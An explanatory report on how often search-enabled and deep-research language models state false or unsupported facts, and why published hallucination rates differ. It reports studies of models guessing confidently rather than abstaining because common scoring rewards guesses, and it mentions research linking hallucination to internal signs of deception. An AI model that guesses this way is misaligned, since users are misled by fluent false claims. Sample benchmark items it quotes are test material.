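# How often AI models with search and deep research get facts wrong, and why users disagree about it

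## What counts as a hallucination when a model can search the web?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the words before it. People use these chatbots to look things up, and some answers contain errors that are hard to spot because the false sentences are as fluent and specific as the true ones around them. Researchers call such errors hallucinations, a term that came into use before chatbots could search the web. Leading chatbots can now search before they answer, and some spend many minutes reading before they produce a long report with citations. Searching prevents some kinds of error but makes others possible, and researchers disagree about which errors count as hallucinations.

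### From question to answer

A model that answers closed-book uses only what it learned in training. Developers first train it on a very large body of text. This stage, called pretraining, adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next word well. A second stage, post-training, turns the result into an assistant that answers questions. The model retains a fact in its numbers if the training text gave it enough support, but it doesn't keep the text itself, so it can't look anything up when it answers. Some errors come from training, which may have supplied no fact, a false one, or one that is now out of date. Others arise as the model writes, because it produces a plausible continuation whether or not it has a fact to base it on. For example, citations have a very regular form (surname, title, journal, year), so a model can write a convincing one for an article that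 doesn't exist.

In search mode, the model can send queries to a search tool. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a simple version and an agentic one. In the simple version, the model passes the user's query to the tool and relays information from the top results, without planning. The agentic version uses a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The model runs searches while it reasons, looks at the results, and either searches again or stops. It can run a search, open a page, or look for something within a page.

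Every step of answering with search can go wrong. In OpenAI's main programming interface, the model chooses whether to search, which users may not know, so a person who has switched search on may still get an answer written without it. If the model searches for the wrong terms, it never finds the right page. The search tool may rank an old or careless page first, and developers can restrict it to stored copies of pages, which may be out of date. The tool returns a limited amount of text by default, so the model may miss an exception further down the page. It may also misread a passage it does receive. When the model writes its answer, it mixes what it has just read with what it learned in training and attaches citations, but nothing in this step guarantees that a linked page supports the sentence beside the link. The model also often consults more sources than it cites.

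Deep-research mode runs the same loop for longer. OpenAI's *Deep research* guide describes models that work in many steps and can spend tens of minutes on a task. Microsoft's *web search* guide, for customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, describes a mode that may open many pages before writing a synthesis with many citations. It recommends the mode for uses including legal and scientific research. Deep research is not clearly separate from ordinary agentic search. For deep research, OpenAI advises using a general reasoning model with its reasoning setting turned up. OpenAI's *Web search* page recommends GPT-6 Astra, another general model, for any question that needs several sources, because it can refine its searches as it reads.

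A longer run gives the model more chances both to catch mistakes and to build on them. If the opening plan leaves out part of the question, the model never searches for that part, and the report has a gap that readers can't find by checking its citations. If the model misreads a page early on, it may base later queries on the misreading. It also condenses notes from what may be hundreds of pages into the final report, and can easily lose qualifications when it does.

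### Kinds of error

In this imaginary example, a haulier asks a chatbot whether a truck may cross the Harrow Bridge. The county's website gives a limit of 18 tonnes per vehicle. Each row below shows a different way the answer can fail.

| Kind of error | Example | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source: the cited work does not exist | The answer cites a 2014 article, "Load Tests on the Harrow Bridge", that nobody wrote | Writing, above all closed-book |
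| Unsupported claim: the cited source exists but does not say this | The answer says that engineers strengthened the bridge in 2019 and links to the county's page, which mentions no such work | Writing, when the model attaches citations |
| Misreading: the source covers the point and the answer changes it | The answer gives the limit as 18 tonnes per axle | Reading |
| Outdated source: the source once was right | The answer repeats the 18-tonne limit from an old page, and the county has since lowered it to 12 | Search results, or old training text |
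| Omission: the answer leaves out something relevant | The answer gives the limit and does not mention that trucks may not cross at night | Planning, query or reading |
| Wrong inference from correct facts | The answer correctly states that the truck weighs 11 tonnes and its load 9, and concludes that it may cross | Reasoning, after the reading is done |

These kinds of error overlap. Someone who checks citations will record a misreading as an unsupported claim, because in both cases the page exists but does not say what the answer says. An unsupported claim can still be true, since engineers may really have strengthened the bridge in 2019. The outdated limit is false even though its source supports it. A checker who goes through the answer sentence by sentence will miss an omission, because there is no sentence to mark. Similar errors occur in legal research, such as misread statutes and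 missed cases.

### The dispute over the word

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where researchers used it for output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. Chatbots often answer with no document to compare against, and many writers came to use the word for any fluent statement that is false. Liu and colleagues show how much these usages differ with an example in which a model receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies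 factual questions might not, because it is true.

Some researchers judge hallucination by the information the model had, rather than by whether its answer is true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it was given. It treats factuality, or truth about the world, as a separate problem, because judging it requires an authority outside the model. In the paper's example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and it names Tokyo. The answer is false, since Paris had hosted the Games by then, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it agrees with the training data. A true statement can also be a hallucination, for example if a document claims that the 2024 Games took place in Cape Town and the model,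 asked what the document says, replies Paris. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) and *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) also separate hallucination from factuality. *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark, excludes retrieval errors, stale training data and faulty reasoning from its definition.

The other camp counts falsehoods as hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) starts from a similar definition and lists types that include logical inconsistencies and confusion about dates, which are close to what Fan and colleagues leave out.

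Neither definition is simply a broader version of the other. Only the second camp counts the outdated weight limit and the bad sum as hallucinations, and only the first counts the unsupported claim about engineers if it turns out to be true. An engineer repairing a system has good reason to separate search failures from failures to stick to the page, since they need different fixes, but the haulier has no use for the distinction. A definition that excludes retrieval errors leaves out much of what can go wrong when a model searches, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust one.

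Liu and colleagues propose settling the definition by having researchers state what they treat as the truth, which part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A hallucination is then any claim that is false by those settings, and a claim that nobody can check against them counts as unknown. This works as a checklist, but it leaves the settings to each study, and Liu and colleagues accept that the choice can be subjective when sources disagree. A definition broad enough for both camps is that a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is either false or not supported by its sources. Any particular study may count only the false statements or only the unsupported ones.

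Scott Alexander (2026), in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes models sound mad when they are guessing, as students do in exams. As a schoolboy, he filled in C on multiple-choice questions he couldn't answer. But when a question asked who did something, he was too ashamed to write "John Smith", even though the name had a tiny chance of being right. A model has no shame, and training has taught it that guesses are sometimes rewarded. Alexander first wanted to call the errors lies, and he points to research in which models show internal signs of deception while they hallucinate. Friends talked him out of it by arguing that the model isn't hiding a better answer.

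His claim that training does not punish wrong guesses is imprecise. Pretraining does penalize a model for giving low probability to the word that came next, though it gives no special credit for declining to answer. "Guess" also describes closed-book errors much better than other errors. A model that repeats an old page, or misreports a limit per vehicle as a limit per axle, had retrieved a source with an answer in it.

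### Why models guess, and what search changes

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, find causes in both stages of training. Suppose that the pretraining text contains no mistakes at all. Some of what it holds follows patterns, as spelling does, and models learn those well. Other facts are arbitrary. Nothing about a person predicts their birthday, and a date that appeared once, in an obituary, leaves too little trace. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's own birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. Their proof links writing to judging. Give a model a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each, and let it accept a statement whenever its own probability for that statement passes a set threshold. Then

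err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is its error rate on the sorting test ("is it valid?"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration, roughly how far the model's probabilities stray from those of the training text. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates. So a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones. By a further theorem, the error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of them that occur exactly once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays occur only once, the pretrained model should get at least a fifth wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the fraction of a sample seen only once to estimate how much remained unseen. Kalai and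 Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already applied it to language models, in a version without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

Post-training reduces these errors, but the way developers score models works against it by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". Even a randomly guessed date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature*, reviewed ten influential tests and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They propose stating the scoring in the question. If an error loses three points, a guess improves the expected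 score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, which had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors on all four but also reduced right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard raised every model's score. The experiment shows that scoring rules determine which remedies look worth adopting. It is weaker evidence that those rules made today's models guess, since it involved no training.

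The theorem about rare facts is a poor explanation for the well-known problem of invented references. Authors publicize their books and articles, so titles tend to appear many times in training text, yet models have often invented references. In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the errors occur instead because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

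Search helps with both problems. A model can look up the obituary instead of relying on what it retained from training, and it can look up a title to check whether the article exists. In the terms of Liu and colleagues, search widens the part of the world that the model can see.

Some birthdays are not online, and some questions have no answer anywhere. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing solid, the usual scoring still rewards a guess over "I don't know." Because a model could abstain instead, OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable. Cossio reports a proof that they are. For any given model, the proof constructs a set of correct answers that the model must contradict at least once. But it allows only one correct output per question, so it counts "I don't know" as a failure, whereas Kalai and colleagues treat it as valid. Both results can be true because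 they use different definitions of hallucination.

Search also doesn't prevent errors that occur after the model has found the right page. Liu and colleagues note that even with perfect retrieval, a model may misinterpret what it has fetched, or fail to resolve a conflict between two pages or between a page and what it learned in training. Retrieval helps most when the answer is a single fact that somebody has written down, and much less when the model must work the answer out. In the example of the truck on the Harrow Bridge, the model had both weights and the limit but still had to add the weights.

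## Why do published hallucination rates for the same model differ so widely?

Researchers who agree on what a hallucination is can still publish very different rates for the same model because they divide the errors by different totals, ask different questions, and use different people or programs to mark the answers. Changing only the total they divide by can raise the rate from 21% to 79%.

### Four formulas

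| Name | Formula | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-level rate | wrong claims ÷ all claims checked | How likely a single statement is to be wrong |
| Response-level rate | answers with at least one error ÷ all answers | How likely an answer is to contain an error |
| Wrong-answer rate | wrong answers ÷ all questions | How often a question gets a wrong answer |
| Artificial Analysis rate | wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions) | How often the model answers wrongly when it fails to answer correctly |

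Claim-level and response-level rates suit long answers, which can be partly right. The other two suit tests where every question has one short answer. This report names the last one after Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the best-known figures of this kind.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that, without search, the model answered 46.9% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, declined to answer 26.6% and got 26.5% wrong. These results give three different hallucination rates. The wrong-answer rate, which counts all questions, is 26.5%. Out of every 1,000 questions, the model answered 734 and got 265 wrong, so 36.1% of its answers were wrong. That is also the claim-level rate, since each answer makes a single claim, and the response-level rate if abstentions don't count as answers. The Artificial Analysis rate is 49.9%, which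 is the 265 wrong answers divided by the 531 questions the model didn't answer correctly.

Any of these figures could appear in a headline as the model's hallucination rate. The 36.1% figure is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to believe an answer the model has given, because an abstention can't mislead them. The 49.9% figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the model recognizes gaps in its knowledge.

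### How AA-Omniscience works

The questions came from AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of closed-book knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. Each question has a short, exact answer that only an expert is expected to know. For example, one asks for the higher heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. A model that replies "25" is partially correct, one that replies "28.0" is wrong, and one that replies that it would need to check a table has abstained.

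The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. Few people who use a chatbot give it any such warning. A second model then grades each answer as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a), and Artificial Analysis calculates

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Partially correct answers therefore enlarge the denominator without counting as errors. The simpler version of the formula, in the table above, ignores them.

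Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which it originally called the Omniscience Index:

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so a guess improves the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it launched the test that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming, but that a model should never make up a fact. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so a model that refused every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth.

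In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with v1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed 600 questions it had made public and others that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It also added new questions and repaired some that were ambiguous or contained errors. Most models score lower on the new set because the questions changed, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared directly.

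On the new set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and 79% of questions answered correctly at its highest effort setting. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. On the old set, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 51% in September, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also answered 4 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Sol. On the old set's leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Astra had a net score of 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43.

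### Why the model that knows most can score worst

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on knowledge but not on hallucination rate. If it got 79% of the questions right and its net score was 67, it must have got about 12% wrong. Its hallucination rate is the share of the 21% it didn't answer correctly that it got wrong, or roughly 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has a rate of 8%. On the old set, an even smaller model had the lowest rate, at 1%.

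These small models don't answer more of the questions correctly than Fable 5.2. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports that, among models anyone can download, larger ones tend to answer more of them correctly. A small model can still have a low rate if it abstains often enough, because the Artificial Analysis formula leaves out correct answers. A model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%, while one that answered 99 out of 100 questions correctly and got the last one wrong would have a rate of 100%.

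Real results for the Claude models in Anthropic's system card, all from the old question set, show the same effect. Anthropic gives the wrong-answer rates, and the other figures are calculated from those rates and the net scores. Some net scores are rounded, so the calculated figures may be off by about a point.

| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
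|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47% | 27% | 26.5% | 36% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 16% | 35.0% | 42% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 18% | 30.3% | 37% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58% | 21% | 21.2% | 27% | 51% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72% | 7% | 21.7% | 23% | 77% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 73% | 6% | 20.9% | 22% | 79% |

Claude Mythos 5 gave the most right answers and the fewest wrong ones, yet it has the worst Artificial Analysis rate in the table. Sonnet 5 has the best rate but gave the fewest right answers. Anyone who chose between them on that rate alone would pick Sonnet 5, which gives more wrong answers both per question and per answer.

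A model's hallucination rate can rise even if the only change is that it answers more questions correctly. Suppose Sonnet 5 learned the answers to 10 of every 100 questions, all of which it now declines. Its wrong answers would stay at 26.5%, but its abstentions would fall from 26.6% to 16.6%, and its hallucination rate would rise from 50% to 61%. In practice, models that answer more questions correctly often guess more too. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the old questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5 and the highest share Artificial Analysis had measured. The hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%, and the two models' net scores were level. Anthropic reports a similar change from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, which abstains less and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

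The rate is still useful because it measures what a model does when it lacks an answer, separately from how often it lacks one. This matters for search because, as Jackson and colleagues argue, a model that can detect the limits of its knowledge is better at deciding when to use a tool. They suggest that models such as Claude 4.5 Haiku may suit that kind of work. Haiku got only 16% of their questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, got 39% right and had a rate of 81%. Haiku declined to answer much more often, so it gave a wrong answer to about 22% of the questions, compared with about 49% for GPT-5. But the answers Haiku did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's. If partially correct answers are set aside, somewhat more than half of each model's answers were wrong.

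Journalists sometimes mistakenly report the hallucination rate as the share of all answers that are wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it that way. But it also gives one model an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of all answers because they add up to 142%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so it answered about 40% of all the questions wrongly. Readers could easily misinterpret Gemini 3 Pro's rate in the same way. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the model leads the index with a hallucination rate of 88%, and explains that a high rate shows overconfidence and doesn't mean that the model knows little.

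### One model, one test, two rates

Published rates can differ even when the model, the test and the formula all have the same names. The Decoder, citing Artificial Analysis, reported a hallucination rate of 55% for Claude Fable 5 when the model came out in June 2026. By September, Artificial Analysis reported 63.6% for Fable 5, still on the old question set.

The cause is unclear, but at least two things could explain the difference. Anthropic sends some requests flagged by its safety filters to an older model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in June that Claude Opus 4.8 had handled 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions put to Fable 5. The published score therefore combines results from two models and could shift if the filters change. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) also upgraded the models that grade some of its tests, and scores rose slightly, though AA-Omniscience may not have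 been one of those tests.

Partial answers can have a similar effect. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, so its answers to the remaining 26.2% were not fully correct. Its hallucination rate of 72.6% accounts for only 23.8% of the questions, so the other 2.4% must have been partially correct. A stricter grader who marked those as wrong would have put the rate at 80%.

### Other questions, other skills

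The choice of questions matters as much as the formula. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's results on 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal set of difficult questions. The model got 60.1% right and was unsure about 12.9%, so it got 27% wrong, compared with 21.7% on AA-Omniscience. Yet its Artificial Analysis rate was lower on 100Q-Hard, at 68% against about 77%, because it abstained more often there.

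Both sets are deliberately hard, as is *HALLUHARD*, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues. But OpenAI has also published error rates for real ChatGPT traffic, which includes many easy requests. Users can rank models by their error rates on a hard test, but they can't use those rates to estimate how often they will see errors in everyday use.

SimpleQA Verified is another closed-book test. Google researchers made it by cleaning up a set of short factual questions from OpenAI and reducing it to 1,000. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. It is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

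F1 = 2c / (1 + t)

where c is the share of questions answered correctly and t is the share attempted. If Sonnet 5 had the same results on SimpleQA Verified as on AA-Omniscience, its F1 would be 54%, and that of Mythos 5 would be 76%. F1 is also more forgiving of guesses than the net score is. A guess raises it whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so Sonnet 5 would gain by guessing at anything it was more than 27% sure of. The net score requires more than 50%. A developer who tuned a model for a high F1 could therefore give it a worse hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

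Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, tests a different skill. It gives a model a document and asks for a summary based only on that document. Another model then checks whether the document supports the summary, and Vectara's leaderboard ranks models by the share of summaries that contain a hallucination. This response-level rate counts any summary that includes a statement the document doesn't support, even if the statement is true.

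A model can do well on Vectara's test and badly on AA-Omniscience because summarizing a page faithfully requires no knowledge of the subject. Of the two, Vectara's test is closer to what a chatbot with search does when it writes from the pages it has read. It doesn't measure whether the model would have found the right page or noticed that the page was out of date.

### The effect of length

Most questions in closed-book tests have answers of a few words. A deep-research report may make a hundred claims or more, and the response-level rate then depends heavily on length. If each claim has a probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent of one another, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability

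1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Claims in the answer | 0.1% of claims wrong | 1% of claims wrong | 5% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7% | 7% | 30% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |

If 1% of a model's claims are wrong, a short answer with 7 claims has a 7% chance of containing an error, and a report with 100 claims has a 63% chance. To bring the report's chance down to 7%, the claim-level rate would have to fall to about 0.07%, or one wrong claim in 1,400. So a company that says 99% of its model's claims are correct and a critic who says most of the model's long reports contain an error could both be right.

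But errors are rarely independent. If a model misreads the weight limit on the Harrow Bridge as a limit per axle, it may then give wrong advice about several trucks. If errors always came in blocks of five, a report with 100 claims would consist of 20 blocks. With a 1% chance of each block being entirely wrong, the claim-level rate would still be 1%, but only 18% of reports would contain an error. Those reports would have between five and six wrong claims on average, compared with between one and two when errors are independent.

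In the most extreme case of clustering, every claim in one report out of a hundred is wrong and the other reports have no errors, so the claim-level and response-level rates are both 1%. Errors can also cluster by subject, if a model makes hardly any mistakes on popular topics and many on obscure ones. If half of all reports had a claim-level rate of 2% and the other half had no errors, 43% of reports would contain an error. Errors could in principle also be spread more evenly than by chance. If each report had exactly one wrong claim, every report would contain an error and the claim-level rate would still be 1%. For reports of 100 claims, a claim-level rate of 1% is therefore compatible with any response-level rate from 1% to 100%, so a study needs to count both.

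Longer answers can also make a claim-level rate look better than it should. If an answer about the bridge makes ten claims and gets only the weight limit wrong, its claim-level rate is 10%. Adding forty true but useless statements about the river and the county lowers the rate to 2%, but the haulier still has the wrong weight limit. Splitting sentences into smaller claims can have the same effect if most of the additional claims are easy to get right. Neither rate reflects how much an error matters unless the researchers also grade errors by severity.

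### What an imperfect judge does to a low rate

Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. The judge also makes mistakes, and when the graded model makes few errors, the judge's mistakes can outnumber them.

Suppose that 5% of a model's claims are wrong and that the judge is right 90% of the time, whether a claim is true or false. Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are wrong, and the judge correctly flags 45 of them. It also wrongly flags 95 of the 950 correct claims. The judge flags 140 claims in total, so the study reports a rate of 14%, nearly three times the true rate. About two thirds of the flagged claims are correct.

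In general, if t is the true rate, s is the share of wrong claims that the judge flags and k is the share of correct claims that it passes, then

reported rate = t × s + (1 − t) × (1 − k)

A judge with 90% accuracy would give a rate of 10% for a model that made no mistakes and 18% for a model with a true rate of 10%. If a developer cut the true rate from 10% to 5%, the reported rate would fall only from 18% to 14%. At a true rate of 50%, missed errors and false alarms cancel out, and above that the reported rate is too low.

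Researchers who know how accurate their judge is can reverse the formula:

true rate = (reported rate + k − 1) / (s + k − 1)

This recovers the 5% from the reported 14%, but the result is very sensitive to k. If the judge passes 92% of correct claims, the true rate is 7.3%. If it passes 88%, the true rate is 2.6%. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check by hand a large sample of the judge's verdicts on claims similar to those in the study.

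Grading answers on AA-Omniscience is fairly easy, because the judge model compares a short answer with a reference answer. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the original judge because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models they tried. Artificial Analysis now uses GPT-5.6 Luna. If the reference answer is wrong, though, the judge will mark a correct answer wrong. Judging a claim in a long report is harder because there is usually no reference answer, so the judge has to find and read the evidence itself.

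Long reports also give the judge more chances to flag a correct claim as wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of correct claims and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one claim in a report of 100 correct claims.

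## How often are current models wrong when they can search?

GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model OpenAI released in December 2025, got very different results in two tests that both let it search. OpenAI measured a hallucination rate below 1% in five fields, including law and finance, using prompts like those people type into ChatGPT. Academic researchers gave the model hard research questions and found that 53% of its claims failed a check against the sources it cited.

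### Everyday questions

The everyday figures come from system cards, the documents in which OpenAI reports its testing of new models. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company collected prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and had several models answer them. A model judge with web access then picked out the factual claims in each answer and marked major and minor errors. Browsing was on, as it is by default in ChatGPT. OpenAI compared two new models with the ones they replaced:

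| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking (reasoning model) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main (fast model) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The reasoning model made about 0.3 wrong claims per answer, compared with about 1.1 for o3. It also made half a correct claim fewer per answer, but that drop is too small for its lower error rate to come simply from saying less.

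Each model's claim-level rate includes minor errors, while its response-level rate counts only answers with a major error. In 100 answers, gpt-5-thinking made about 34 wrong claims, but only about 5 of the answers contained a major error. If errors were independent, about 29 of those 100 answers would contain at least one error, major or minor, compared with about 70 of 100 for o3. Someone who checks every detail would therefore find errors in many more than 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's answers.

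Most ChatGPT users also got most of their answers from a less accurate model. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT sent harder questions to the reasoning model and the rest to the fast one, which made a major error in about one answer in nine. Once users reached a usage limit, ChatGPT switched them to smaller versions of both models.

To check the judge, OpenAI had people assess the extracted claims, and they agreed with the judge 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to catch real errors that the people had missed. The judge flagged only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims, so if people had disagreed with it on 25% of a random sample of those claims, most disagreements would have been over claims that they rejected and the judge accepted. OpenAI describes the opposite, so the sample probably contained a much larger share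 of flagged claims than the whole test did. OpenAI doesn't give the sample's make-up, so nobody can use the 75% to correct the published error rates.

Search makes a large difference on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Without the web, gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong. Fan and colleagues report that it reached 95.1% accuracy with search, and note that about 3% of the test's own answers are probably wrong. On well-documented subjects, models already make so few errors that search can correct little, even in long answers. On LongFact, a public set of prompts asking for detailed answers about people, places and concepts, models in the GPT-5 family can have error rates as low as about 1% without browsing.

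### From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar test on representative prompts and concludes that the new reasoning model is on par with its predecessors or slightly better. The website Aigazine gives the values from the card's charts:

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |
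| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |

GPT-5 Thinking is listed as gpt-5-thinking in the earlier card. Between August and December, its claim-level error rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, but its response-level rate rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. OpenAI may have changed the prompts or the judge, and it warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of older models. The answers had probably become longer too. For errors in 1.1% of claims to put a major error in 7.3% of answers, the average answer must contain at least 6.6 claims, and more if some errors were minor or occurred in the same answer. The figures in the two cards therefore don't form a trend, and only comparisons within one card are safe.

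The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives higher error rates for the same models. It repeats Mashable's report that OpenAI's documentation lists rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, and adds that web browsing lowers the rate for GPT-5.2. Most likely, these are response-level rates without browsing and Aigazine's are rates with it. If so, browsing cut the number of everyday answers with a major error by 31% to 57%, depending on the model.

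OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, reports that the model gave answers with errors 30% less often than GPT-5.1 Thinking, close to the 34% that Aigazine's figures imply. OpenAI ran the test with search on and reasoning effort at its maximum, a setting that many users won't choose. It cautions that the models used to detect errors may make errors themselves. The reported error rate is 0.8% of claims, so these models can have wrongly flagged very few correct claims, but they may have missed incorrect ones. If they missed half of the incorrect claims, the true rate could be about 1.6%.

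In 2026 OpenAI switched to harder prompts in its system cards. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) reports results on three sets: ChatGPT prompts that call for many facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error by an earlier model, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.5 Instant did better than GPT-5.3 Instant on all three. OpenAI chose these prompts to give researchers a sensitive measure of progress and states that the results don't reflect how common errors are in ordinary use.

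In August, new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* reports that in an internal OpenAI test on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and about 62% less common with Luna. These relative figures don't show how often each model was wrong. A 68% fall could take the error rate from 50% to 16%, or from 5% to 1.6%.

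OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test that used only conversations users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI counted how often the model made any factual error and how often it repeated the one the user had reported. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both counts, especially at low reasoning settings. OpenAI expects error rates in this test to be much higher than in production. Each conversation is also one where an earlier model failed, so a new model that was no more accurate overall but failed on different questions would look better on this set. If many of those failures were Sol's, part of Astra's lead may come from how the conversations were selected.

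OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", and none for other companies' models. It doesn't explain whether this is the test on flagged conversations, or whether the rates refer to claims or to answers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the post for Fortune. The published rates changed on launch day from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for Sol, and the original figures were back by the next day. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's by the original figures and about a fifth by the temporary ones.

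OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model and the run. That is a lot for a rate of 4.2%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card has "barely any details about the evaluation" and doesn't even give the number of test items. With 500 items, the 95% margin of error on a rate of 4.2% would be about 1.8 percentage points either way, so one run could plausibly produce 4.2% and another 2%. With 10,000 items, the margin would be about 0.4 points, which is too small to explain that difference, so OpenAI would have to have changed something else.

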